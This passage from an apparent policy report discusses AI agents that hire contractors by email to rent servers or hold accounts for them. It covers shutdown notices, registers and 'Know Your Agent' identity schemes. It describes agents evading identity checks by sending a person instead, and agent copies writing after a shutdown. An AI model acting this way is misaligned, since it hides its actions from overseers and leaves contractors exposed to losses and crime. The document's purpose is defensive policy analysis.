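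When the company shuts the agent down, it should tell everyone on the register that the agent has stopped and that they should not act on further messages from it. The notice should also say whom to call about unpaid bills and anything they still hold. Unlike silence, the notice clearly ends a contractor's authority to act for the company, and it should make her wary if another copy of the agent writes to her. If the bicycle company had written to its contractor on 31 March, she could have closed the server before the first bill, and the whole $3,000 might have been refundable.

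The notice should come from an address the contractor already knows and include a telephone number, because an impostor could send a similar notice. If the operator suspects a crime, it should speak to the bank or the police before writing to the holder, because a complicit mule who learns that the arrangement is over may empty the account.

Nobody seems to have tested whether registers or notices reduce the number of accounts left behind. The main argument for them is that they cost little. They offer no protection against an operator who wants to hide the arrangement, and they won't cover holders the agent recruited through channels the operator doesn't know about.

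### "Know Your Agent"

Several proposals, known as "Know Your Agent", would extend banks' "know your customer" checks to software. Gong suggests that an agent's identity should link its operator, software version, wallet, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. The human or organisation behind the agent would remain legally responsible. A hosting company that received an order from such an agent could then check whom the agent acts for and whether it is authorised to place the order.

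*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes a working system from the company Veldt Labs and credits the phrase "Know Your Agent" to Chaffer (2025). The system scores the trustworthiness of human users, AI agents and automated service accounts on a single scale. If an agent delegates work to a second agent that misbehaves, the first agent's score also falls. In Veldt Labs' own test, the system detected 89% of 1,200 attack attempts. Those attempts came from standard tools for attacking AI models, so the result doesn't show whether the system would notice that an agent had hired someone by email.

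Most of the infrastructure is still young. Mao and colleagues found in early 2026 that Ethereum's draft standard for agents had seen little real use, and Gong cites research that found many agents registered under it were placeholders. Google's Agent Payments Protocol can preserve a record of what a user authorised, but Luitel points out that it doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its limits. The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would require certain agents that act for users to keep records of their actions. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that Britain's FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity, authority and accountability.

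All of these schemes identify the agent, so they work when the agent itself is the customer, but they don't identify an undisclosed holder. If a contractor rents a server for an agent on her own card, the hosting company sees only the contractor and has no agent to check. The schemes might even make holders slightly more useful, because an agent that fails the new checks would have more reason to send a person instead.

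Credentials that name an agent's operator could still help the contractor. Before accepting a job by email, she could ask the agent for one and telephone the operator to confirm it. She would then know whose money she was receiving and whom to call if the emails stopped. A controller with something to hide would probably look for someone who didn't ask.
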